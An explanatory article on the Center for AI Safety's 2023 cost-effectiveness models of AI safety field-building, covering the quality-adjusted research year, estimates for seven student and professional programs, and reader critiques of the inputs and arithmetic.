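# The Center for AI Safety's 2023 cost-effectiveness models of AI safety field-building

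## What the models measure, and why they count research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works on reducing large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. Its work includes research and field-building. Field-building means bringing people into AI safety research, or shifting what existing researchers study, through courses, prizes, stipends and conference events. In July 2023 CAIS published models that estimate how much research these programs produce per dollar. The inputs are guesses made in 2023, and CAIS presented the models as "a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict".

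The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its models on 10 July 2023 in three posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many people in AI safety write. The introductory post, *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs*, explains the method. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies it to four student programs, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* applies it to three programs for working machine-learning (ML) researchers. CAIS also released the Python code, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, under an open-source license, along with a spreadsheet, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*, that defines the inputs and lists their values.

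It is less clear who did the modeling. CAIS wrote that it had "commissioned" the models, and its notes on the code also describe work built for CAIS. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, gave high-level guidance early on and later made a few sanity checks. The EA Forum (2023) lists all three posts under the organization's name alone. The acknowledgments list Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang for guidance, Aron Lajko for research assistance and a number of people for feedback, but they don't name a modeler.

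Some readers found the format difficult. One commented on the Center for AI Safety's student post on LessWrong, the day it was published, that they felt overwhelmed about which post to read and in what order. Natália Mendonça estimated that a quarter to a third of the sentences in the professional post also appear, identically or nearly identically, in the student post, and noted that some paragraphs are also in the introductory post. Zhang replied that CAIS had repeated the disclaimers and the definition of its unit on purpose, and had applied the same analysis to different programs in the two evaluation posts. Zhang conceded that CAIS could plausibly have shortened the description of the model in one of them, but said that keeping it let each post be read on its own.

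The three posts describe the "baseline" programs inconsistently. These programs are hypothetical grants to a single researcher, used for comparison. In the introductory post the grants pay for work on anomaly detection, but in the other two they pay for trojans research, the study of behaviors that an attacker hides in a model and sets off with a trigger. The published baseline figures are for trojans research.

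### The seven programs

The student programs mostly reach people years before they could do research for a living. The Atlas Fellowship offered selected high school students a scholarship and a 10-day in-person program on rationality, with some AI safety content. ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was CAIS's summer course in ML safety for undergraduates, which CAIS had discontinued and replaced by the time of the posts. The "student group" is a composite representing an expensive, high-engagement club at a top university, similar to the AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The undergraduate stipends come from the ML Safety Student Scholarship, which pays undergraduates who have an opportunity to do ML safety research.

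The three professional programs all took place at large ML conferences. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition for work on trojans. The NeurIPS ML Safety Social was a social event at NeurIPS, one of the biggest annual ML conferences. The NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop took paper submissions, gave awards for some of them, and also drew people who had not submitted papers.

Budgets run from $5,200 for the social to $9 million for Atlas. CAIS modeled each program as if it had not happened yet, so even costs and the number of participants are uncertain in the models. Many of the values, however, come from recent runs of the same programs.

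### The quality-adjusted research year

To compare a high school fellowship with an evening event, CAIS needed a common unit. It chose the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a name that echoes the quality-adjusted life year with which health economists compare treatments. One QARY is a year of work that meets seven conditions:

1. It is a full year of research labor, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.
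2. A research scientist does the work, as opposed to a professor, an engineer or a PhD student.
3. The scientist has average ability for the ML research community.
4. The topic matters as much to AI safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making models withstand inputs that someone has designed to fool them.
5. The scientist is at peak productivity.
6. The work happens now.
7. The scientist stays in the AI profession.

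Work that departs from these conditions counts for more or less than one QARY. For example, an early-career year counts for less, as does a year of research that might not happen because the researcher leaves AI.

Conditions 2, 3 and 4 require explicit exchange rates, which CAIS defines by how it would trade one hour of research for another. *Scientist-equivalence* is the value of an hour from a given type of researcher relative to an otherwise similar hour from a research scientist. *Ability* is the same comparison between a given researcher and one of average ability. *Relevance* compares an hour on a given topic with an hour on adversarial robustness. CAIS sets the relevance of trojans research at 10, meaning it would give up ten hours of adversarial robustness work for one otherwise similar hour on trojans. Evidence can inform these rates, but they express what CAIS would choose, and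 an organization with other views can substitute its own.

The models use coarse weights for each type of researcher: 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. An hour of a professor's time therefore counts as much as a hundred hours of an engineer's. The two evaluation posts give no justification for these weights. In the comments under the Center for AI Safety's student post, one defender of the model justified the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students on the grounds that few people become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times the citations of the average PhD. Nobody there made a similar case for the professor's weight.

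The weight of 10 for a professor matters even for programs that no professor attends, because students may later become professors. CAIS gives PhD students a weight of 0.1 while they are studying and an expected weight of about 0.67 after graduation. It calculates the expected weight by multiplying the chance of each later job by that job's weight and adding up the results. A 5% chance of a professorship would contribute 0.5 to that sum, as much as a 50% chance of a job as a research scientist.

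To get from these pieces to an estimate, CAIS multiplies them together at each moment of a career and adds up the result over 60 years from the start of the program:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labor × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Research labor here is the share of a full working year that the person spends on research, and productivity is relative to that person's own peak. The time discount comes from the research discount rate, which CAIS sets at 20% per year by default, so research that starts *t* years from now gets a weight of 0.8 to the power *t*. The posts also give a version with scientist-equivalence and ability outside the integral, treating both as constant over time. For PhD students, that can only be true within a single career stage, because their scientist-equivalence jumps from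 0.1 to 0.67 between stages.

The factors are multiplied together, so a year of research with a relevance of 0 adds nothing to the total, however able the researcher is. Doubling any one factor throughout a career doubles the total.

CAIS does this calculation twice, once assuming the program runs and once assuming it doesn't. The program's benefit is the difference between the two results, summed over participants, so a participant who would have done the same research anyway adds nothing to it. CAIS then divides the benefit by the program's expected cost to get cost-effectiveness, in QARYs per $1 million.

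### A small worked example

The student post starts with a hypothetical program that costs $200,000 and supports 10 undergraduates. Each of them graduates in two years and works until 60 years from now, for a career of 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so the scientist-equivalence is 0.02. Their ability is average. With the program, they work on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1. Without it, they have the same careers but work on topics that CAIS gives a relevance of 0. The post also assumes that everyone is always at peak productivity, nobody leaves AI, and later research is worth as much as research today.

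Each participant produces 0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the program and none without it. Ten participants therefore produce 11.6 QARYs. The program costs $0.2 million, so it produces 11.6 / 0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million.

This imaginary program changes what scientists study but doesn't make anyone more likely to become a scientist. In the full models, a program can do both, and the two effects multiply.

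The example also counts future work as much as work done today, which greatly inflates the yield. Applying the default 20% discount rate, with no other change, reduces the 58 years of work to the equivalent of about 2.9 years today, so the yield falls from 58 QARYs per $1 million to about 2.9. At that rate, most of a student's career is too far in the future to count for much. CAIS defends the rate by arguing that people who enter a young field early have an outsized influence on it. With all adjustments applied, CAIS estimates that the four student programs yield between 4.7 and 340 QARYs per $1 million.

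### Why stop at research?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) expected many of its readers to agree in principle that explicit models are useful, since cost-effectiveness analysis has long been central to effective altruism. But it expected that few of them used such models for AI safety, partly because AI safety programs may be harder to evaluate than programs in global development or animal welfare. CAIS gave two reasons to use them anyway.

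Models can improve decisions about field-building. Using one requires writing down what a favorable view of a program depends on, and this helps show which fact would be most worth learning next, how large the program should be, and how to split money between it and the alternatives. Models can also improve arguments between organizations. If one funder prefers programs for students and another prefers programs for professionals, they may agree about nearly everything except how much research eight years from now is worth today. Putting a number on that lets them see where they disagree. At CAIS's discount rate, one research year now is worth about six research years starting eight years from now. For somebody who thinks research becomes 20% *more* valuable with each year of delay, it is worth about 0.23 of one.

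CAIS ultimately wants to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, and it considered measuring programs in "basis points" (hundredths of a percentage point) of that risk. This would make very different programs comparable, but it would require strong assumptions about how extra research makes the world safer. The components of a QARY are easier to check, since organizers can count the people who came to a workshop and look at what they worked on afterwards. Organizers can also change these components more easily, so they get feedback sooner.

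It is reasonable to stop at research years, but scoring relevance involves some of the same difficulty as estimating risk. To give trojans research a 10 and other topics a 0, CAIS already needs a view about which research makes AI safer, which is a good part of what it would need to estimate risk. The QARY avoids only the last step, estimating how much a given amount of useful research reduces risk.

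CAIS says the most important limitation is that the unit covers only researchers and programs that produce research. Work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders doesn't count, so a student who leaves a program to write AI legislation adds nothing to the program's score. The estimates also leave out any benefits that Atlas, which had broader aims, produced outside technical AI safety research. The unit may be a poor fit even for research organizations. CAIS suggested that high-impact citations might matter more for a research lab. To address these limitations, it proposed either modeling how QARYs affect later outcomes or setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but the July 2023 estimates do neither.

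The models also assess each program in isolation. If a student group supplies the stipend scheme with its best applicants, neither gets credit for the combination. CAIS listed several other omissions, including threshold effects (a field might need a certain number of people before it can sustain itself), diffuse effects, and what organizers learn from running a program. For these reasons, it said that the models should support decisions but not determine them, and that a program with a low score could still deserve a place in a portfolio. It also said that it did not necessarily fully endorse the figures.

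The ingredients of a QARY are easy to check, but that does not mean that anyone had checked them. CAIS drew its default values from its own staff and from surveys of practitioners, who had direct experience of the programs. It wrote that most of the assumptions were second-hand and followed "a short moment of thought". CAIS then adjusted them ad hoc to make them consistent with one another and to deal with disagreements between its staff and the practitioners. It also redefined some parameters after the practitioners had answered, so their answers were to somewhat different questions from the ones the model uses.

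The inputs for Atlas are even less reliable, because its key organizers were too busy to discuss them. CAIS tried to compensate by leaning toward optimism wherever it was deeply unsure about an outside program, but Atlas still ranked last of the seven.

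## Estimating the student programs, from budget to research years

CAIS started each student estimate from the small worked example above, in which every participant adds 1.16 QARYs. It then replaced the example's assumptions in four stages: first the cost and number of participants, then their chances of a research career, then their ability and the relevance of their work, and last their productivity, their chance of staying in AI and the discount for time. According to *Parameters*, a guide to the code's input files, each stage copies the previous stage's inputs and overwrites some of them. In the guide's simplified example, the chance that a student pursues AI safety is fixed at 2% in the first stage and becomes a probability distribution with a mean of 10% in the second.

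The table shows each program's benefit in QARYs after each stage, using figures from the Center for AI Safety's student post. The last column is the final benefit divided by the budget.

| Program | 1. Cost and participants | 2. Careers | 3. Ability and relevance | 4. Productivity, staying in AI, time discount | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 130 | 350 | 3,100 | 43 | 4.7 |
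| MLSS | 64 | 90 | 340 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group | 180 | 170 | 980 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 28 | 130 | 900 | 17 | 340 |

Only the stage 4 figures are CAIS's estimates of the benefit. The earlier figures are intermediate steps that leave out large adjustments. In the 3,100 for Atlas, for example, research in 2070 counts as much as research in 2023.

### Budgets and participants

CAIS splits each budget into fixed costs (buying property, designing the program) and variable costs, which grow with the number of participants (stipends, advertising). It shows the number of participants only in a chart, but dividing the stage 1 benefit by 1.16 gives an estimate, because each participant still adds 1.16 QARYs at this stage.

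| Program | Budget | Fixed costs | Variable costs | Participants (approx.) | Budget per participant (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | $9,000,000 | $1,360,000 | $7,640,000 | 110 | $80,000 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | $4,800 | $325,000 | 55 | $6,000 |
| Student group | $350,000 | $68,000 | $282,000 | 155 | $2,300 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | $1,900 | $48,000 | 24 | $2,100 |

For MLSS, this can be checked with the formula in *Parameters*, which sets the cost at $4,500 per student plus $10,000 for every seven students, or about $5,900 each. At that rate, $325,000 covers about 55 students.

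CAIS treats each budget as a target. It subtracts the average fixed cost, works out how many hours of labor the rest can pay for, and then lets the actual hours vary randomly around that number. For Atlas, MLSS and the stipends, the money spent almost completely determines the number of participants, because a student costs money only if they take part. A student group has less control over how many people turn up, so its number of participants is uncertain even when the budget is known. For the group, CAIS counts only students who are new that year, about a third of those it expects to have meaningful contact with it.

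Atlas is already far behind at this point. It has about twice as many participants as MLSS, on 27 times the budget.

### From student to researcher

The second stage replaces the assumption that every participant has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist with probabilities for a series of career steps. Students must first pursue technical ML safety seriously, for example by getting a relevant research internship. They may then get into a top PhD program. With or without a PhD, they must then get a job at a well-known research institution. CAIS multiplies the probabilities along each path, weights the jobs at the end by scientist-equivalence, and adds up the results to get the expected scientist-equivalence per participant.

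The expected weight of 0.67 for PhD students after graduation comes from the three jobs they may get:

P(scientist) × 1 + P(professor) × 10 + P(engineer) × 0.1 ≈ 0.67

The student post gives the total, 0.67, but not the three probabilities behind it. For example, a 5% chance of becoming a professor, 15% of becoming a scientist and 20% of becoming an engineer would produce that total. Professors would then account for three quarters of it. The chance of becoming a professor can't be above 6.7%, because that alone would bring the total to 0.67.

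This stage raises the stipends' benefit more than fourfold, from 28 to 130 QARYs. Atlas rises from 130 to 350 and MLSS from 64 to 90, while the student group falls from 180 to 170. CAIS attributes these changes to the difference each program makes to expected scientist-equivalence. The stipends may gain the most proportionally because they go to undergraduates who already have a research opportunity, many of whom have probably passed the first hurdle.

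Some of Atlas's gain comes from CAIS's decision to lean toward optimism about outside programs. CAIS gives the example of the scientist-equivalence of participants who don't do a PhD, which it set much higher for Atlas than for the other programs.

### Ability and relevance

In the third stage, CAIS makes average ability depend on how many students a program supports. At the modeled sizes, average ability is about 1.1 for Atlas participants, 0.9 for MLSS students, 1 for stipend recipients and for undergraduates in the student group, and 1.5 for PhD students in that group.

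These differences are small, partly because CAIS defines ability as the research ability a participant would have *if* they became a researcher, and it didn't believe that IQ predicts much among people who get that far. CAIS accepted that, judging by publication records, the ability of established researchers might reasonably vary by several orders of magnitude, but said it might be much less confident about such differences in advance.

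Relevance has a much larger effect. For each program, CAIS drew two curves for the relevance of the average participant's research over time, one with the program and one without it. The curves with the program drop at the end of the PhD because CAIS assumes that some former undergraduates and high school students then move away from the most relevant topics. MLSS and the student group have the same curve without the program, so CAIS assumes that participants in both would otherwise have done equally relevant work. It also assumes that the student group changes participants' plans more than MLSS does.

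The benefit of Atlas rises almost ninefold at this stage, from 350 to 3,100 QARYs. Its participants are only about 10% more able than average, so relevance accounts for the remaining factor of about eight. The benefit of the stipends rises about sevenfold, that of the student group nearly sixfold, and that of MLSS less than fourfold.

### Productivity, leaving AI, and time

The last stage lowers the estimate by far more than the third stage raised it. CAIS adjusts for the lower productivity of early-career researchers and the chance that people leave AI, and applies the 20% discount rate. The discount rate has a large effect because most participants' research is years away. The curves for these factors are nearly the same for every program except Atlas, whose participants are younger.

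The estimates for MLSS and the stipends fall by a factor of about 50. Atlas's falls by about 70, because high school students start doing research later. The student group's falls by about 20, because some of its members are already PhD students and will do research soon. The student group was far behind Atlas after the third stage (980 QARYs to 3,100), but it therefore ends slightly ahead (50 to 43).

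### Why the stipends come first

CAIS wrote that no single factor explains the ranking. It attributed Atlas's low score to its very high cost per participant, and MLSS's mainly to how little the course changed the relevance of students' later research. The student group benefited from reaching many people for its budget and from including PhD students, and the stipends did well on every factor.

Cost per participant seems to matter more than that summary suggests. After the first stage, when the programs differ only in cost and size, the stipends yield 560 QARYs per $1 million, the student group 520, MLSS 190 and Atlas 15. The order stays the same through every later stage, but the gaps change. The stipends end up with more than twice the student group's yield, while MLSS's yield falls from about 13 times Atlas's to 4 times.

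Atlas does much better per participant. Its final benefit is about 0.4 QARYs per student, compared with 0.3 for the student group and 0.1 for MLSS. Only the stipends do better, at about 0.7. If Atlas had cost $6,000 per student, as MLSS did, it would have produced more than 60 QARYs per $1 million by these figures, over three times as many as MLSS.

CAIS counts Atlas's full $9 million budget as a cost but credits the program only with technical AI safety research, although Atlas also had broader aims. CAIS also modeled recent versions of each program, which may disadvantage Atlas because it was about to reduce the stipends it paid to participants. Atlas's key organizers hadn't checked the inputs, either. The 4.7 estimate is therefore a weak basis for judging Atlas as a whole. It is better evidence that spending $80,000 per high school student is an expensive way to get safety research, since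 Atlas would still rank behind the student group if its estimate were ten times higher.

The low score for MLSS had less practical importance, since CAIS expected the course's replacement, Intro to ML Safety, to be more cost-effective.

### The baseline grants

CAIS also estimated the benefit of funding researchers directly. One hypothetical grant pays $500,000 to fund a research scientist for a year, and another pays $250,000 to fund a PhD student for five years. In both cases, the grant moves a researcher with an ability of 10 from work with a relevance of 0 to trojans research, which has a relevance of 10, and the benefit stops when the funding ends.

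The scientist's grant produces 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million, and the PhD student's produces 8.7, or 35 per $1 million. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the summary of its student post that student groups and stipends "compare favorably" with these baselines. The stipends do, at 340 QARYs per $1 million. The student group, at 140, is more cost-effective than the PhD student's grant but somewhat less so than the scientist's.

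One reader asked how a single year of funding could be worth more than 80 years of research, and whether CAIS was counting indirect effects, such as scientists who go on to mentor others. The estimate did not include indirect effects. A second reader worked out most of the answer, and a reply defending the model confirmed it. Multiplying a relevance of 10 by an ability of 10 makes one year worth 100 QARYs before discounting. At a 20% discount rate, research spread over the coming year is worth on average about 90% as much as research done today, which reduces the 100 to about 90. The reply attributed the rest of the drop, to 84, to the scientist being slightly below peak productivity.

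For the PhD student, the same reply gave a rough calculation:

100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (scientist-equivalence) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (time discount) = 12.5

The reply added that correcting the errors in these rough numbers would bring the result down to 8.4. The published table has 8.7, and nobody explained the difference. Correcting the discount alone would raise the 12.5 to about 15, because a 20% rate over five years starting now gives an average weight of about 0.6. To get 8.7, productivity and any remaining factors have to average about 0.29 instead of 0.5. Part of the reason may be that students are less productive early in the degree, as another reply pointed out, but nobody published the full calculation. The first reader also asked why one grant lasts one year and the other five, but the replies didn't explain.

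The comparison with the student programs depends heavily on the assumed ability of 10 for the scientist and the PhD student. CAIS described this as similar to assuming that the funder reliably picks unusually productive researchers. If both had average ability, the scientist grant would yield about 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly less than MLSS, and the PhD grant would yield about 3.5, less than Atlas. Given CAIS's caution about judging ability in advance, an ability of 10 is easier to defend for a scientist with a publication record than for a new PhD student.

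### Questions about the inputs

Another reader looked for that 10 in the code. Every ability parameter they found in the input files was 1, and when they had the program print the average ability for all the models, it also appeared to be 1. They asked in the thread where the 10 came from and got no reply.

The published 84 must include another factor of 10, because a relevance of 10 and an ability of 1 can't produce more than 10 QARYs in a year. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says the code has a separate folder for assumptions and defaults that several analyses share, so the value could be there. That would explain why the input files didn't contain it, but it's harder to reconcile with the printed averages. An average ability of 1 for every model would also conflict with the 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 that CAIS reported for student participants. If the code does use 1 throughout, the baselines are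 a bigger problem than these differences, which have little effect on the ranking of the four programs.

Some time after publication, another reader asked what the adjustments for researcher type were based on and how CAIS had estimated average ability. They also couldn't tell which programs improved participants' research topics the most, or why. They wondered whether Atlas gained so much in the third stage because CAIS thought its participants would otherwise have done no useful AI work. More generally, they wanted to know which critical inputs behind each result came from evidence, such as the programs' feedback surveys, and which were CAIS's own views.

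The Center for AI Safety's spreadsheet documents the inputs in one tab, the values the model derives from them in another, and the most contentious definitions in a third. The student post doesn't separate practitioners' answers from staff judgment for individual results. The reader also asked whether the estimates had led CAIS to change which programs it ran, but the thread has no replies to these questions either.

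## Estimating the prize, the social and the workshop

The three professional programs are for people who already do machine-learning research. In CAIS's estimates, these programs don't make anyone more likely to become a researcher, so all of their benefit comes from changing what people study. CAIS assumes that this change is tiny for the average participant, but the programs reach hundreds of people cheaply.

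The Center for AI Safety's professional post starts with an imaginary program, as the student post does. The program costs $100,000 and reaches 100 research scientists of average ability, who would otherwise spend the next 60 years on topics with a relevance of 0. It gives each of them a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. Each scientist therefore adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, and the program yields 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

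CAIS then replaces the example's assumptions in the same four stages as for the student programs. The table shows the benefit in QARYs after each stage.

| Program | 1. Cost and participants | 2. Researcher types | 3. Relevance | 4. Productivity, staying in AI, time discount | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 120 | 45 | 360 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | 180 | 400 | 2,100 | 150 | 29,000 |
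| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | 340 | 710 | 5,200 | 360 | 3,300 |

The challenge has the lowest yield of the three, but it is still slightly ahead of the undergraduate stipends, which have the highest yield of the student programs, at 340. All three beat the baseline grants to individual researchers.

Ability doesn't affect these results because CAIS set it at 1 for everyone. CAIS reasoned that these programs don't select their participants, so a larger program should draw people of about the same ability as a smaller one.

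### Contenders and attendees

CAIS counts two kinds of participants: "contenders", who submit work to a competition or workshop, and "attendees", who only come to an event. The challenge has only contenders, the social has only attendees, and the workshop has both. Someone who submits a paper to the workshop and also attends it counts only as a contender.

CAIS set a low threshold for counting someone as an attendee. Attendees of the social were people who stayed for more than five minutes, and attendees of the workshop were people who watched at least one complete presentation. Both numbers are rough estimates.

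Each participant adds 0.6 QARYs in stage 1, so dividing the stage 1 benefit by 0.6 gives the approximate number of participants. The costs per participant are CAIS's own rounded figures.

| Program | Budget | Fixed costs | Awards | Event costs | Participants (approx.) | Cost per participant (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | $12,000 | $50,000 | none | 200 | $300 |
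| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | $2,700 | none | $2,400 | 300 | $15 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | $6,200 | $100,000 | $520 | 570 | $200 |

The small remainder of each budget pays for labor that grows with the number of participants, such as judging entries.

For an event, the number of attendees depends on how much money goes to the event and how many people each $1,000 can support. Prizes are more complicated, because the number of contenders depends on how much each can expect to win, which in turn depends on the number of contenders. CAIS looks for the point where the two agree:

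expected award = total award money / number of contenders

With $50,000 in awards and 200 contenders, for example, the average contender can expect $250. If 400 people entered, each could expect only $125, which might be too little to attract that many. If 100 entered, each could expect $500, and more people would want to join. The model solves for the number of contenders at which the expected award is just enough to attract that many people.

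### How much depends on professors

Stage 1 counts every participant as a research scientist. Stage 2 uses a mix of scientists, professors, engineers and PhD students, each weighted by scientist-equivalence (10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer). This change more than doubles the estimated benefit of the social and the workshop, but cuts the challenge's benefit by more than half because a much higher share of its contenders are engineers.

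The average attendee at the social therefore counts as about 2.2 scientists. Only professors count for more than 1, so they must make up between 13% and 21% of the attendees and account for at least 60% of the social's benefit at this stage. If a professor counted as 1 scientist instead of 10, the stage 2 figure for the social would fall by more than half.

### A small shift in what people study

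The Center for AI Safety uses the Trojan Detection Challenge to show how it scores a change in research topics. It assumes that, before the challenge, the scientists, professors and PhD students who enter are 50% likely to be working on relevant trojans research, with a relevance of 10. Otherwise they work on topics with a relevance of 0.1. Their average relevance is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

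While they work on their entries, everybody is doing trojans research, so the average rises to 10. Afterwards, 2% of all their research shifts to trojans for good, and the other 98% stays as it was:

0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15

Half of the research that "shifts" was already on trojans, so only about one hour in a hundred changes topic. CAIS notes that this could mean every contender changes course very slightly, a few change completely, or something in between. It assumes that engineers return to their previous work.

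Most of the benefit for a scientist who enters comes after the challenge ends. Two full-time weeks on the challenge would add about 0.2 QARYs (4.95 × 2/50), while a rise of 0.1 in relevance over the rest of a 60-year career adds about 0.44 after discounting.

According to CAIS, the workshop doesn't make contenders' research much more relevant while they prepare their papers, but it has a similar effect on what they do later. One possible reason is that CAIS gave awards to authors who added an analysis of existential risk to the appendix of their paper. CAIS also expects a very slight shift among attendees at both events. Across the three programs, the lasting rise in relevance is about 0.05 to 0.1. The imaginary program raised it by only 0.01, which is why stage 3 multiplies the benefits by five to eight.

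Stage 4 then divides all three estimates by about 14. The time discount explains nearly all of this, because at 20% per year, 60 years of steady research is worth only about 4.5 years of research today. The research these three programs affect starts immediately, while most of the student programs' benefit comes later, so the adjustment is smaller than for the student programs and barely changes how the three compare with each other.

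### Why the social can't simply grow

The social ranks first in cost-effectiveness because it is so cheap. It produces less than half as many QARYs as the workshop, but on about a twentieth of the budget.

A funder couldn't spend $1 million at the social's estimated yield of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, because that would pay for about 190 socials and there are only a few very large ML conferences each year. Spending more on a single social wouldn't help much either. CAIS's curves show that the social scales less well than the workshop, and CAIS concluded that a funder with a sizable budget and only these programs to choose from would probably want to run several at once. It also mentioned repeating a program at other conferences or on other research topics, but did not model this.

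The scaling curves are weak evidence. They depend on three parameters, which CAIS set "very informally" to make the model match survey answers about the number of participants at the default budget. For other budgets, CAIS relied on intuition, and it advised readers to treat the results with "healthy skepticism".

### A cheaper workshop and a different prize

CAIS also estimated two hypothetical variants. The first is the same workshop with $75,000 less in awards. It costs $35,000 and produces 250 QARYs, or 7,000 per $1 million, roughly double the real workshop's rate.

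The total benefit still falls from 360 QARYs to 250, so the last $75,000 of award money buys about 110 QARYs, or roughly 1,500 per $1 million. That is much less than the workshop's average, but more than the published estimate for the challenge or any student program. On these figures, cutting the awards makes sense only if the money can go to something more cost-effective than most of the programs CAIS modeled.

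The second variant is a candidate prize for research on power aversion (making AI systems avoid seeking power). CAIS gives this topic a relevance of 100, ten times that of trojans. The prize is otherwise the same as the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with $15,000 less in awards. It costs $50,000 and produces 490 QARYs, or 9,900 per $1 million.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that moving the prize from a topic with a relevance of 10 to one with a relevance of 100 makes its benefit ten times greater, but its table shows an increase from 26 to 490 QARYs, a factor of about nineteen. CAIS doesn't explain the difference, which may come from what it assumes contenders work on before the prize.

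If the contenders' average relevance starts at 5.05, as in the trojans challenge, moving 2% of their research to a relevance of 100 adds 0.02 × (100 − 5.05) ≈ 1.9. That is about nineteen times the 0.1 added for trojans, which fits the table. If instead half of the contenders were already working on power aversion, as half of those in the challenge were already working on trojans, their average would start at 50.05 and the same shift would add only 1.0. That is ten times the figure for trojans, which fits the text.

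This is only an inference, and it doesn't fit perfectly, because the smaller awards should also attract fewer contenders and a nineteenfold increase leaves almost no room for that. The first of the two assumptions seems more realistic for a topic that few people worked on in 2023, but it also means the prize would have to move people much further from their existing research. CAIS assumes it would move the same 2%.

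### Where the relevance figures came from

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, asked about this kind of assumption in a comment on the LessWrong version of the post. He said the estimates for the social and the workshop seemed to rely heavily on how many "conversions" to more relevant research they produced, and that he couldn't find an explanation of where those numbers came from.

Oliver Zhang of CAIS replied that CAIS had asked practitioners which topics participants would study with and without each program. It then multiplied the share of research on each topic by CAIS's relevance score for that topic, and added up the results. His example was the people who submitted papers to the workshop, which received about 107 from distinct groups of authors. Practitioners guessed that, without the workshop, about 3% of these papers would be on topics with a relevance of 100, 30% on topics rated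 10, 30% on topics rated 1, and most of the rest on topics rated 0.1. Zhang said the average came to 3.41.

The listed shares give a different answer:

0.03 × 100 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.1 ≈ 6.3

The first two groups alone contribute 6. Zhang also listed a handful of papers that the workshop might produce, but these are far too few to bring the average down to 3.41. Leaving out either of the first two groups would bring it to about 3.3, close to Zhang's figure, so one of the shares in the comment may be wrong, or the calculation may have missed one. Zhang linked to the script with the full calculation, which may use different shares from the comment.

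The error, if there is one, probably has little effect on the workshop's score, which depends on how much relevance changes, not on where it starts. The extra papers matter more. Practitioners expected the workshop to produce 0.05 papers with a relevance of 100 (a one-in-twenty chance of a single paper) and 0.25 with a relevance of 10, none of which would otherwise exist. They also expected six less relevant papers, each with a 30% chance of existing only because of the workshop. Together these would raise average relevance by about 0.09, within the range of 0.05 to 0.1 that CAIS gives for the three programs. More than half of the increase comes from the 0.05 papers with a relevance of 100.

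Zhang called the process "far from" perfect and said that CAIS would in future want to survey participants before and after a program. In a footnote to the post, CAIS describes asking practitioners as "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after the program with those of a control group.

But Zhang also argued that conversions matter little for how the programs compare. Leaving aside the engineers in the challenge, about whom CAIS could be more confident, the programs' effects on relevance differ by a factor of only about 2, while cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20 and average scientist-equivalence by about 7.

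Filan was not persuaded. He still didn't know where the practitioners' numbers came from or why they believed them. He wrote that a model like this might help an organization turn its own intuitions into decisions, but that it wasn't obviously very useful to anybody else, except for learning what those intuitions were. He also pointed out that the chart Zhang had cited changes the conversion rate equally for every program, so their relative cost-effectiveness stays the same. It would presumably change if workshops produced 100 times as many conversions as socials, or the reverse. Filan added that he hadn't tried very hard to understand the spreadsheet and the script, and that he might have written something different if he had.

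Filan's argument is stronger. The factor of 2 comes from the same guesses he was questioning, so it can't show that the true effects are similar. Zhang's argument shows only that if the effects are similar, cost and the number of professors determine the ranking.

### Half a research year per attendee

A reader on the EA Forum tried to trace the social's result through the code. They said they weren't at all confident they had understood it, but they found that the benefit came from an increase in attendees' average relevance from 0.206 to 0.2574. A 25% increase from a single social seemed surprising to them.

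The percentage looks large mainly because attendees start from a low base. The absolute increase is 0.0514, about half that for the scientists in the trojans challenge. It is also just over five times the 0.01 in the imaginary program. This matches the jump from 400 to 2,100 QARYs in stage 3, so the reader seems to have found the right numbers.

When they ran the code, it gave an average of about 310 attendees, equivalent to about 680 scientists after weighting. This is enough to reproduce the published result fairly closely:

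680 × 0.0514 × 4.5 years ≈ 157 QARYs

The published figure is 150, and the lower productivity of some attendees and the chance that they leave AI can explain the rest. (The reader's run also gave 150 for the social and 360 for the workshop, but only 21 for the challenge, where CAIS had published 26.)

The social therefore produces about 0.5 QARYs per attendee, although some attendees stayed for little more than five minutes. The reader found this hard to believe and wondered whether CAIS knew of a particularly valuable collaboration that had started there. The estimate is this high partly because of the weight given to professors, and partly because the model assumes that the change in people's research lasts for the rest of their careers. If the change lasted only one year, the social would produce about 30 QARYs instead of 150, which is still nearly 6,000 QARYs per $1 million.

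The reader also asked about the line of code that produces the increase, which adds 0.2 × 3 to (2/10) × 100 for a total of 20.6. The code then divides that total by 400 to get an average per attendee. The reader took this to mean that 103 people each gained 0.2. Zhang's description of the workshop suggests another interpretation, in which the 100 is a relevance score and the 2/10 is an expected number of people. In that case, about 97% of the social's benefit would come from a one-in-five chance that a single attendee switches to a topic like power aversion. Both interpretations give the same total, so the arithmetic can't show which is right.

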